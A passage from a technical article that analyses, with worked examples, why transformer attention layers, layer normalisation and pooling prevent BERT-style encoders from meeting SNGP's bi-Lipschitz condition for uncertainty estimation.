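The released code has the same design. The TensorFlow tutorial for BERT with SNGP loads a standard pretrained encoder, fine-tunes all its weights, and replaces only the classification head with one that contains both the GP layer and the spectral normalisation. A run from November 2026 reached an accuracy of 96.7 per cent and an AUPR of 0.90 after three epochs. This broadly reproduces SNGP's published performance, but the tutorial doesn't test versions with only one of the two parts.

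Normalising the pooler with a bound of 0.95 limits how far it can stretch distances, because the tanh function never increases them. But the pooler has no residual connection, so it can still map different sentences to the same point and normalisation does not make it bi-Lipschitz. The procedure does not limit how much the 12 transformer blocks stretch or shrink distances.

Normalisation could still help by keeping inputs to the tanh function out of the range where it is nearly flat. Inputs of 2 and 4 give outputs of 0.964 and 0.999, which differ by only 0.035. If rescaling the weights divides both inputs by four, the outputs are 0.462 and 0.762, which differ by 0.30. The GP layer could then distinguish sentences that the original pooler had nearly merged. This would explain a gain from normalising one layer, though neither paper tests it. The encoder would also have to keep the sentences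 apart, and the experiment did not constrain its attention layers.

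## Why dot-product attention breaks the condition

Each attention layer in a transformer is the branch of a residual block, so the residual-block proof would cover attention if every such branch had a Lipschitz constant below 1. Spectral normalisation cannot ensure this. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, however small its weight matrices are, provided none is zero.

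### The attention formula

Write the $n$ tokens of an input as the rows of a matrix $X$. One attention head computes

$$\mathrm{Att}(X) = P\,XW_V, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn each token into a query, a key and a value, each with $d$ coordinates. The dot product of a query and a key is a score. Applying the softmax to each row of scores gives $P$, and output $i$ is the average of the values weighted by row $i$ of $P$. A layer normally runs several heads in parallel and combines their outputs with one more matrix.

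The spectral norm of a dense layer's weight matrix limits how much the layer can stretch the distance between any two inputs. Attention computes both the averaging weights and the values being averaged from the input. Suppose a small change in one token shifts a tenth of its attention from one value to another. The output moves by 0.1 if the two values are 1 apart, but by 100 if they are 1,000 apart, even though the weight matrices are the same.

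Dot-product attention breaks the condition because of the two multiplications around the softmax, of queries by keys and of attention weights by values. Doubling every token quadruples the scores and doubles the values. The softmax itself is not the cause. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/2, correcting a value of 1 in earlier work.

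### The variance in the slope

The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let $a$ be the product of the query and key weights, and let the value weight be 1. Output $i$ is then $f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}x_j$, where the weights $P_{ij}$ are proportional to $e^{a x_i x_j}$. Differentiating with respect to the token's own input $x_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = P_{ii} + a\,x_i P_{ii}(x_i - f_i) + a\Bigl(\sum_j P_{ij}x_j^2 - f_i^2\Bigr).$$

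The bracket at the end is a variance. It measures how widely the tokens are spread when token $j$ counts with weight $P_{ij}$.

Spreading the tokens out also spreads the scores, so the softmax may put nearly all its weight on one token, which can keep this variance small. Kim and colleagues avoid this by setting $x_i = 0$. Every score in row $i$ is then zero whatever the other tokens are, so each weight is $1/n$. The middle term vanishes, and the slope is $1/n$ plus $a$ times the ordinary variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

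Take three tokens $(0, t, -t)$ with all weights equal to 1. Their variance is $2t^2/3$, so the slope of the first output in the first token is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2t^2}{3} = \frac{2t^2+1}{3}.$$

The slope is 1 for $t = 1$, 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. No weight has a norm above 1, so spectral normalisation with $c = 1$ would leave this layer unchanged. With a smaller bound, the slope would still grow, but only at larger token values. If the query and key weights were 0.1 instead of 1, tokens ten times larger would produce the same scores and slopes.

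The steep region is narrow. With $t = 100$, moving the first token from $-0.03$ to $0.03$ switches its attention from the token at $-100$ to the token at $100$, and the first output changes from about $-95$ to about $95$. Outside this range, the output hardly changes.

Kim and colleagues extend the proof to vector tokens, multiple heads, and other ways of measuring distance. The result still holds when the queries and keys have bias terms. When they searched numerically for inputs with the steepest slopes, the slopes kept growing without levelling off. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses the same argument to justify replacing dot products in an uncertainty estimation method.

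### Two inputs that nearly merge

An unbounded slope violates the upper bound of the bi-Lipschitz condition. Showing that the lower bound fails requires a separate example, because a steep branch can still push inputs apart.

In this constructed example, the block outputs $X + \mathrm{Att}(X)$ for three scalar tokens. The query and key weights are 1 and the value weight is $-0.5$, so the block subtracts half of the attention-weighted average from each token. The two inputs differ only in their first token.

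| Token | First input | First output | Second input | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0000 | 1.424 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5002 | 3 | 1.5069 |
| 3 | −3 | −1.5002 | −3 | −1.5000 |

In the first input, token 1 gives equal weight to all three tokens, whose average is 0, so it stays at 0. In the second, token 1 starts at 1.424 and gives a weight of 0.904 to the token at 3 and 0.096 to itself. The weighted average is 2.848, and subtracting half of it from token 1's value leaves almost 0.

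The inputs are 1.424 apart and the outputs about 0.007 apart, so the block keeps less than half a per cent of the distance. If the branch had a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, the outputs would be at least 0.712 apart. The RBF kernel between the two outputs is 0.99998, so a Gaussian process fitted to these features could not distinguish the inputs.

This block also maps some distinct inputs to the same output. Changing the sign of every token changes the sign of every output, and reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. If an input has an output of the form $(0, s, -s)$, then flipping all its signs and swapping its last two tokens gives a mirror image with the same output. One such input, found numerically, is approximately $(1.4156, 2.9857, -3)$, whose mirror image is $(-1.4156, 3, -2.9857)$. The two inputs are 2.83 apart, so the block has no positive lower Lipschitz constant,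 even with tokens restricted to $[-3, 3]$.

### The invertibility test

Kim and colleagues tested a related property on larger layers. If the branch $f$ of a residual block is contractive, different inputs always have different outputs, and a simple procedure recovers the input from the output $y = x + f(x)$. It starts from a guess $x_0$ and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = y - f(x_k).$$

Each round multiplies the error by at most the Lipschitz constant of $f$, so the error shrinks to zero.

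They used eight-head attention layers with random weights, on inputs of 64 tokens with 64 coordinates each. They multiplied the attention output by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 before adding it to the input. To provoke the failure the proof predicts, they set one token to zero and drew the others at random. They ran the procedure on 128 such inputs and recorded the largest reconstruction error. Dot-product attention failed the test. Their replacement, L2 attention, computes scores from distances instead of dot products, and it passed when the multiplier was small enough.

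The procedure can fail even when no two inputs share an output. For example, the map $x + 2x$ is invertible, yet the procedure doubles the error in every round. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a block can be invertible even when its branch is not contractive. The block constructed above, however, does map different inputs to the same output. If the procedure is used to recover $(0, 3, -3)$ starting from $(0.001, 3, -3)$, the error in the first token initially triples each round, and the procedure settles at a different input, with a first token near 1.42.

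### Bounded inputs

The main reply to the theorem is that real inputs are bounded. The slopes grow without limit only if the tokens do, and most transformers normalise the tokens before attention, which limits their size. Attention, like any function with continuous derivatives, is Lipschitz on a closed and bounded set of inputs. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) suggests controlling the layer's smoothness through the size of this set, for instance by projecting tokens onto a ball of fixed radius.

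Kim and colleagues grant the point but see three difficulties:

- A finite constant can still be very large.
- The input range of each layer depends on the weights of the layers before it, which complicates the analysis of a deep network.
- A sigmoid would force every layer's inputs into one fixed range, but where it is nearly flat, the gradients needed for training would almost vanish.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large the constant can be. Let $R$ be the largest length of any token, and let $A = W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt{d}$ combine the query and key matrices. For one head and $n$ tokens,

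$$\mathrm{Lip} \;\le\; \sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n}.$$

The bound grows with the square of the token length and the square root of the number of tokens. With $\|A\| = \|W_V\| = 1$, it has these values:

| Largest token length $R$ | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 77 |
| 10 | 3,468 | 6,930 |
| 15.5 | 8,333 | 16,650 |

The last row uses the approximate mean token length that Castin and colleagues found in one of their BERT models. That model's actual weight matrices do not have norm 1, so the row illustrates the scale and is not an estimate for BERT.

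Growth with $R^2$ comes from the variance in the slope. Growth with $\sqrt{n}$ arises more simply, when many tokens attend to the same one. Suppose 100 tokens all give their full attention to one token, and the value matrix leaves tokens unchanged. Moving that token by 0.1 moves all 100 outputs by 0.1, for a total distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. The layer has stretched the change tenfold, even though the attention weights did not change.

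Growth with $\sqrt{n}$ is unavoidable at realistic lengths. When the value matrix is the identity, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1 + (n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the eigenvalues of $A$. In pretrained BERT and GPT-2, $R^2\gamma$ is between about 100 and 1,000. The exponential term is then negligible for any sequence that a model could process, and the constant is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$, or 5 for 101 tokens.

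For extremely long sequences, a different bound takes over. It does not depend on $n$ but grows exponentially in $R^2$:

$$\mathrm{Lip} \;\le\; \|W_V\|\,(1 + 3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

With unit norms, this bound is about 30 for $R = 1$ and 39,000 for $R = 2$. One token set against a large cluster of identical tokens can come close to this exponential growth, but sequences in practice are far too short for this case to matter. Nearly the same bounds hold for masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

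### Typical inputs and worst cases

Most inputs are much less extreme. If the tokens of a fixed input all grow by the same factor, each row of $P$ usually ends up with all its weight on one token, and the local slope approaches a limit of at most $\|W_V\|\sqrt{n}$. The exceptions are inputs where two or more tokens tie for the highest score. Castin and colleagues show that these inputs have zero volume, so a random input is almost never an exception. The input in the proof is an exception because the scores for its token at zero are all tied.

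This result describes the slope at a single input, but the bi-Lipschitz condition must hold for every pair of inputs. In the example with tokens at $\pm 100$, the slope is small at both $-1$ and $1$, but the output changes sharply between them.

Castin and colleagues also measured how much attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 stretch small changes to their inputs. They split *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens and recorded the tokens entering an attention layer. They then used power iteration to find the largest stretch factor at each input. On real text, this factor grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, so sixteen times as many tokens only doubled it. On inputs that they designed to be difficult, it grew as $\sqrt{n}$. In pretrained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than that, apparently because longer sequences also had larger token vectors. Feature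 collapse depends on how far the layers can shrink distances, which these experiments did not measure.

### A bound that uses the attention weights

The bounds above depend only on the sizes of the weights and tokens. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, obtained a tighter one by including the attention weights at the input in question. Let $J$ be the matrix of all the layer's slopes there, and $p_i$ the attention weights in row $i$, written as a column. Then

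$$\|J\| \;\le\; \|W_V\|\Bigl(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i\bigl\|\mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_ip_i^\top\bigr\|\Bigr).$$

The last factor measures how strongly the softmax reacts to its scores. If $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in a row, the row's contribution is at most $p_{(1)}(1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)})$. This bound reaches its maximum of 0.5 when a token divides its attention equally between two others. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.03, and for uniform attention over 196 tokens it is 0.005. Attention is therefore most sensitive when a few tokens have similarly large weights.

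At the tokens $(0, 10, -10)$ with unit weights, the largest stretching factor is 67. The new bound gives 134, and the one by Castin and colleagues gives 624. Yudin and colleagues also tighten Castin's bound to $\|W_V\|\sqrt{n}\,(1 + 2R^2\|A\|)$, which gives 348. An earlier local bound, from *SpecFormer* (2024), grows with the square of the number of tokens.

Yudin and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs to compare the bounds in ViT-L, a large vision transformer that divides each picture into 196 tokens. Their own bound was the tightest across the layers and heads. Their estimate of the softmax's sensitivity exceeded the true value by 3.5 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the best earlier formula.

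They also turned the estimate into a training penalty that pushes each token's attention towards either a single token or an even spread. On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced the local slopes of a smaller vision transformer. The model's accuracy under one type of adversarial attack, which changes pixels slightly to cause errors, rose from 13.1 to 18.9 per cent, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 91.1 to 88.8 per cent. The penalty acts only at the training inputs and discourages only stretching, so it does not protect against feature collapse.

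### Why a finite constant is not enough

If an attention branch has a Lipschitz constant of 67, the residual-block argument gives an upper factor of $1 + 67 = 68$ and a lower factor of $1 - 67 = -66$. Every function satisfies that lower bound, because distances cannot be negative. Bounding the inputs therefore restores the upper half of the bi-Lipschitz condition, but it restores the lower half only if the bound on the branch's Lipschitz constant falls below 1. In the constructed example, the two inputs that merge have tokens between $-3$ and $3$, so restricting the block to that range would not separate them.

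For that block, the improved bound by Yudin and colleagues guarantees a contractive branch when

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{3}\,(1 + 2R^2) < 1,$$

which requires every token to be smaller than about 0.28. The scores then lie between $-0.08$ and $0.08$, and the largest attention weight in a row is at most 1.17 times the smallest. The guarantee holds only where the layer does little more than take a plain average.

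Another way to make the branch contractive is to shrink its output. Attention is proportional to its value matrix $W_V$, so the lower bound by Castin and colleagues limits how large $W_V$ can be. If $W_V$ is $v$ times the identity, the Lipschitz constant is at least $v\sqrt{n-1}/2$ at realistic lengths, so $v$ must be below 0.2 for 101 tokens and below 0.02 for 10,001. Staying below these limits is necessary but may not be sufficient. To be certain, one would divide the output by the full upper bound, which is about 8,300 in the example with $R = 15.5$ and 100 tokens. At an ordinary input where attention stretches changes tenfold, the branch would then contribute about a thousandth of the change that the shortcut carries.

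Castin and colleagues consider such a division promising for vision transformers, whose sequence length is fixed. For text, they warn that dividing by a bound that holds at every length would remove much of the layer's expressive power on short sequences.

### Spectral normalisation applied to attention

Researchers have also tried to limit the weights of attention layers because steep layers make training unstable. Qi, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant*, observe that instability often coincides with a rapid increase in the network's Lipschitz constant. When Kim and colleagues trained small language models with a fixed learning rate, those with dot-product attention failed to train with more than 10 layers. Models with L2 attention trained successfully with 18 layers, the most that fitted on their hardware.

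*ViTGAN* (2021) used spectral normalisation in a generative adversarial network, where one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator was a vision transformer with every weight matrix scaled to a spectral norm of 1, and training progressed very slowly. The researchers suspected that small norms in the feedforward layers drive all the tokens towards the same vector, so they multiplied each normalised matrix by the spectral norm it had at the start of training.

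The next table gives results on CIFAR-10. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better.

| Attention in the discriminator | FID with norm 1 | FID with initial norm |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 10.2 | 8.51 |
| L2 | 168 | 8.36 |

L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, yet it trained far worse under the strict norm limit of 1, so the difficulty is not peculiar to dot products. With the looser limit, dot-product and L2 attention differ by only 0.15, which is too little to interpret without repeated runs. The looser limit is not meant to make the branch contractive, so the version that trains well does not satisfy the premise of the residual-block proof.

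In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) explain part of the link between weight norms and stability. They tracked the entropy of the attention weights, $-\sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$, which is $\log n$ for uniform attention and 0 when all the weight is on one token. In unstable training runs, the entropy fell close to zero around the time the loss began to oscillate or diverge.

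To test the connection between attention entropy and training stability, they abruptly made the attention scores of a vision transformer ten times larger. Early in training, this made the entropy collapse and training become unstable. At epoch 50, the same change reduced entropy less, and the model recovered but lost some accuracy. They still consider it unclear whether low entropy causes the instability.

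Their theorem gives the lowest entropy that a row can have. For unscaled scores, let $\sigma = \|W_KW_Q^\top\|\,\|XX^\top\|$ and $\beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{n/(n-1)}}$. Then

$$\mathrm{Ent}(P_i) \;\ge\; \log\bigl(1 + (n-1)\beta\bigr) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{n(n-1)}\,\beta}{1 + (n-1)\beta}.$$

For 100 tokens, this minimum is 4.61 at $\sigma = 0$, 2.48 at $\sigma = 5$ and 0.05 at $\sigma = 10$. Smaller query and key matrices therefore keep attention more evenly spread, but $\sigma$ also depends on the size of the input. For 100 tokens of BERT's width, 768, each normalised to length $\sqrt{768}$, the norm of $XX^\top$ is at least 768. Even if the query–key product has norm 1 and the scores are divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, as in BERT, $\sigma$ is at least 96 and the guaranteed entropy is practically zero. The theorem gives a reason to avoid large norms, but it doesn't guarantee that normalising the matrices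 will keep attention spread out.

Low entropy also reduces the bound by Yudin and colleagues. The jump between the tokens at $\pm 100$ suggests how both findings can hold. Attention that has collapsed onto one token is flat around most inputs but extremely steep near the points where it switches to another.

Zhai and colleagues tested ordinary spectral normalisation on ImageNet with ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer. Training was stable, but accuracy reached only 69.8 per cent. Their own method, σReparam, normalises each matrix in the same way and then multiplies it by a learned number $\gamma$:

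$$\widehat W = \frac{\gamma}{\|W\|}\,W.$$

σReparam reached 81.9 per cent with the same optimiser and number of epochs, and also without layer normalisation before each branch, so fixing the norms at 1 lowered the result by 12 percentage points. σReparam also made training less sensitive to its settings. The ordinary transformer diverged under seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up, while all eight worked with σReparam.

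Because $\gamma$ can take any value, σReparam can represent every network that the original weights could, including those with steep attention layers. It changes the course of training but does not bound the Lipschitz constant of any layer.

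## Layer normalisation, pooling and text inputs

A standard transformer would not be bi-Lipschitz even if every attention layer were contractive, because layer normalisation discards the overall size of each token vector and pooling discards most of the numbers in the final layer. Text inputs are also difficult because no simple distance between sentences matches the difference in their meaning.

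### How layer normalisation changes distances

Layer normalisation acts on each token separately. For a token $x$ with $D$ coordinates, whose mean is $\mu$ and whose variance is $\sigma^2$, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The examples below use $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

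Without $\epsilon$, layer normalisation gives a token and any positive multiple of it the same output, as in the earlier example from SNGP's output layer. For example, it maps both $u = (1,-1,1,-1)$ and $100u$, which are 198 units apart, to $u$. It also maps $(6,4,6,4)$ to $u$, because subtracting the mean removes the 5 added to each coordinate. The lower Lipschitz constant is therefore zero.

A positive $\epsilon$ barely changes this. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the outputs for $u$ and $100u$ differ by about 0.00001, and adding the same number to every coordinate still has no effect on the output.

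The upper bound fails for tokens whose coordinates are nearly equal, because the division then magnifies tiny differences. The next table shows how many times further apart the outputs are than the inputs for $(\delta,-\delta,\delta,-\delta)$ and its negative.

| $\delta$ | Stretch with $\epsilon = 0$ | Stretch with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 302 |
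| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 316 |

The matrix of slopes explains both failures. Kim and colleagues derive it in a form that, with $\gamma = 1$, becomes

$$J = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\left(I - \frac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - \frac{(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top}{D(\sigma^2+\epsilon)}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The slope is zero when all coordinates rise together. Along $x-\mu$ it is $\epsilon/(\sigma^2+\epsilon)^{3/2}$, which is about 0.00001 for a token with standard deviation 1. In every other direction it is $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$, so no slope exceeds $\epsilon^{-1/2}$. For $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ this limit is 316, and for $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$ it is a million.

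Kim and colleagues measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, which gives a bound of about $D\epsilon^{-1/2}$ times the largest entry of $\gamma$. They call this bound loose. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* gives nearly the same bound for a transformer designed for uncertainty estimation, but it proves only the upper half of the bi-Lipschitz condition.

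*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses layer normalisation without $\epsilon$ and concludes that it is not Lipschitz. The paper reports that a single layer normalisation could make training severely unstable unless the learning rate started low and rose gradually. It replaces layer normalisation with an operation that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

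### Pre-norm and post-norm

The effect on a whole block depends on where the normalisation sits. With $f$ standing for an attention layer or feedforward network, the two usual designs are

$$\text{pre-norm: } x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad \text{post-norm: } \mathrm{LN}(x + f(x)).$$

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, describe post-norm as the design of the original transformer and of BERT, and found it hard to train. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm transformer reached a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of about 34 when the learning rate was raised gradually, but only 8.45 when it wasn't. Pre-norm transformers trained well without the gradual rise. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), pre-norm is now prevalent, though *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) revives post-norm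 for very deep networks.

Suppose $f$ halves its input. In a pre-norm block, the branch adds $0.5u$ to both $u$ and $100u$. The shortcut bypasses the normalisation, so the outputs are $1.5u$ and $100.5u$, still 198 units apart. In a post-norm block, both outputs are $u$. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing transformer, also notes that post-norm transforms the running sum of the blocks' outputs at every step, whereas pre-norm never normalises it directly.

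In a pre-norm block, the shortcut carries the information, but the branch can still cancel it. If $f$ multiplies its input by $-c$ and $\epsilon$ is zero, the block computes $x - c\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$. This is zero for every token with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$, so later layers cannot distinguish these tokens. Spectral normalisation with a bound of 0.95 does not prevent this, because it permits $c = 0.95$. When $\epsilon$ is included, ruling out the cancellation requires the Lipschitz constant of $f$ to be below $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or about 0.003 for $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. The residual-block proof applies to the whole branch, including the normalisation, which is why Kim and colleagues consider the Lipschitz constant of layer normalisation relevant in pre-norm designs.

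Pre-norm helps with the upper bound because it limits the size of the inputs to dot-product attention, which then has a finite Lipschitz constant. A normalised token with 768 coordinates, the width of BERT, has a length of at most $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. For 100 such tokens and weight matrices of unit norm, the tightened version of Castin's bound on the constant is 15,370. Multiplying by 316 for the normalisation gives a bound of about 4.9 million for the branch. This is a worst case, since the factor of 316 does not apply to tokens with a standard deviation near 1, but it is far above the limit of 1 that the lower bound requires.

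A newer design, studied in *Peri-LN* (2025), also normalises the output of each branch, so the update becomes $x + \mathrm{LN}(f(\mathrm{LN}(x)))$. This gives a different kind of lower bound. With 768 coordinates and no learned rescaling, two branch outputs for the same token position differ by at most 55.4. Each branch can therefore reduce the distance between two token vectors by at most 55.4, whatever the weights are. Twelve transformer blocks contain 24 branches, so token vectors more than 1,330 units apart at the start cannot merge before the final normalisation, but the bound does not rule out merging for closer pairs.

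In a post-norm block, even a branch with a Lipschitz constant of zero can cause the block to map different inputs to the same output. Suppose the branch $f$ always outputs $(2,-2,2,-2)$. The two tokens in this example already have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ | $(-0.2, 1.4, -1.4, 0.2)$ |
| After the addition | $(3, -1, 1, -3)$ | $(1.8, -0.6, 0.6, -1.8)$ |
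| After normalisation, without $\epsilon$ | $(1.34, -0.45, 0.45, -1.34)$ | $(1.34, -0.45, 0.45, -1.34)$ |

The inputs are 1.79 units apart, and the addition leaves that distance unchanged. But the second sum is 0.6 times the first, so layer normalisation maps both to the same output. No limit on the branch's Lipschitz constant can prevent this.

If the branch is constant, such a merger can happen only when the branch's output is longer than the tokens themselves. DeepNorm, a post-norm variant, computes $\mathrm{LN}(\alpha x + f(x))$, where $\alpha$ depends on the network's depth. A large $\alpha$ makes the branch small relative to the shortcut, which makes such a merger less likely, though DeepNorm was designed to stabilise training.

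### The final normalisation

A pre-norm transformer usually has one more layer normalisation after its last block, just before the output layer, as Xiong and colleagues describe. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) explains that this step is there because the last block's output is the sum of all the branches and usually has a high variance. The normalisation removes the size of the hidden vector, which the shortcuts had preserved, before a Gaussian process could use it.

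That variance also affects differences in direction. *Peri-LN* notes that the token vectors of a pre-norm transformer can grow exponentially with depth. If their standard deviation reaches 100, the final normalisation divides the distances between them by about 100. Two vectors 5 units apart end up at most about 0.05 apart, so the RBF kernel between them is 0.999. Learned rescaling or a shorter kernel length-scale could restore the difference.

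Losing a vector's size may do little harm if its direction carries the meaning. Liu and colleagues point out that sentence encoders are meant to represent similarity in meaning by cosine distance. This distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, and so does the kernel of a Gaussian process on normalised features.

### Pooling many tokens into one vector

A transformer outputs one vector per token, but a classifier needs a single feature vector for the whole input. Pooling turns the $n \times D$ array of final token vectors into $D$ numbers. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 32 tokens in their experiment on requests to a digital assistant, so BERT's last layer produced up to $32 \times 768 = 24{,}576$ numbers, which pooling reduced to 768 for the output layer.

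By the theorem about dimensions, no map between spaces of these sizes can be bi-Lipschitz. Wherever the pooling is differentiable, the input array can change in at least 23,808 independent directions without changing the pooled vector to first order.

One common pooling method averages the token vectors. Let $w = (1,1,-1,-1)$. The sequences $(u,-u)$ and $(w,-w)$ both average to zero, although they are 4 units apart. Averaging also shrinks changes to individual tokens. If only one of 32 token vectors moves by 1 unit, the average moves by 1/32.

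BERT instead uses only the final vector of its classification token and discards the other 31. Information about the rest of the sentence can reach this token only through attention. Suppose the token gives a word 1 per cent of its attention in some layer. If changing the word moves its value vector by 10 units and leaves the attention weights the same, the classification token's attention output moves by 0.1 units. Later layers may amplify or remove that difference.

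These examples use arbitrary arrays, and real sentences produce only some of them. There are finitely many token sequences of limited length, so a network could in principle give each one a different feature vector. A vocabulary of 30,000 allows more than $10^{143}$ sequences of 32 tokens, and 768 real numbers are enough to distinguish them. Any map that gives different outputs to different inputs in a finite set is bi-Lipschitz on that set for some pair of constants, because the smallest and largest stretch factors are both positive and finite. For text, the condition is therefore useful only if the lower constant $L_1$ is large enough, and a value of $10^{-12}$ would not help a Gaussian process.

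### Distance between sentences

The constants also depend on how one measures the distance between two sentences. Sentences are made of discrete tokens and differ in length, so one cannot subtract them as naturally as two pixel arrays of equal size.

Edit distance is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sentence into another. "The payment is late" and "The payment is not late" are one edit apart but have opposite meanings. "My transfer hasn't arrived on time" shares no words with the first sentence but means nearly the same thing.

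Another option is to pad the shorter sentence and compare the two sentences' token embeddings, the learned vectors that enter the first layer, position by position. Adding "Please note that" at the start then shifts every later word, so the distance is large even though the request has not changed. The network ignores padding, but the distance calculation needs a value for it.

Liu and colleagues distinguish the surface distance $d_S$, which compares pixels or tokens, from the semantic distance $d_X$, which reflects meaning. For two inputs, let

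$$\rho = \frac{d_X}{d_S}.$$

Contraction means the semantic distance is smaller than the surface distance, as with a paraphrase or faint noise in a photograph. Expansion means the semantic distance is larger, as when "not" is added to a sentence. The ratio of semantic to surface distance is therefore below 1 for contraction and above 1 for expansion, although the paper's definition pairs contraction with a high $\rho$.

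Their defence of SNGP is that preserving surface distance still gives some protection to semantic distance. If the features satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition for $d_S$, substituting $d_S = d_X/\rho$ gives

$$\frac{L_1}{\rho}\,d_X \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; \frac{L_2}{\rho}\,d_X.$$

For $L_1 = 0.5$, $L_2 = 2$ and an expansion of $\rho = 10$, the distance between two inputs' features is at least 0.05 times their semantic distance. This guarantee is weaker than before, but it still excludes collapse.

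However, the constants in this inequality depend on the pair of inputs. Constants that hold for all inputs would require upper and lower limits on $\rho$, which may not exist for language. Two different sentences with exactly the same meaning have a semantic distance of zero, but a positive $L_1$ keeps their features apart, so no finite upper constant works for them. The proposition by Liu and colleagues allows a semantic distance of zero, so it fails in this case.

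### The risk of preserving the wrong distance

Preserving surface distance can also force a sentence's features to be closer to those of its negation than to those of its paraphrase. Suppose the negated sentence about the payment has a surface distance of 1 from the original, and the paraphrase has a surface distance of 8. With $L_1 = 0.5$ and $L_2 = 2$, the negation's features lie between 0.5 and 2 units from the original's, and the paraphrase's lie at least 4 units away. If the original is the only training point in the earlier Gaussian-process example, the variance is between 0.29 and 0.98 for the negation but practically 1 for the paraphrase, so the model would be less certain about the paraphrase even though it means the same as the original.

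This happens whenever the ratio of two surface distances exceeds $L_2/L_1$ and the semantic distances have the opposite order. Tighter bi-Lipschitz constants make it more common because they make feature distances match surface distances more closely.

The same mismatch affects OOD detection. A banking assistant should recognise "What is my account balance?" but be uncertain about "What is my work-life balance?" The two sentences are close on the surface, so the upper bound keeps their features close too. The lower bound stops those features from becoming identical, but it also separates rewordings that have the same meaning, which can cause false alarms. In images, shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel reverses every pixel, which gives the largest possible pixel distance even though the picture looks the same.

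Liu and colleagues accept that their guarantee is loose, but argue that it still protects the network from extreme distortion and needs no outside data. They describe SNGP's improved results on images and text as perhaps surprising, because surface and semantic distance diverge in those domains. The text result supports their argument only weakly, because their BERT experiment left the transformer blocks unconstrained.

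Data augmentation and pretraining are proposed ways to give a network knowledge of meaning. Augmentation can teach it to respond to an added "not", and pretraining on a large collection of text teaches it which sentences are similar. Neither method bounds how much the network distorts semantic distance for unfamiliar sentences, so whether a pretrained transformer preserves that distance has to be measured directly, for example by comparing feature distances with people's ratings of how similar sentence pairs are in meaning.

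## Attention layers with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A transformer could satisfy the premise of the residual-block proof if each attention layer had a known Lipschitz constant. That constant would also have to be small enough that the layer still had some influence on the features after its output was divided by the constant.

### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product between a query and a key with the squared distance between them:

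$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_iW_Q - x_jW_K\|^2}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its derivative grows with the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, and this variance is unbounded because a token can give equal weight to tokens that are arbitrarily far apart. If attention scores are based on negative squared distances instead, remote tokens get almost no weight, so they add little to the variance.

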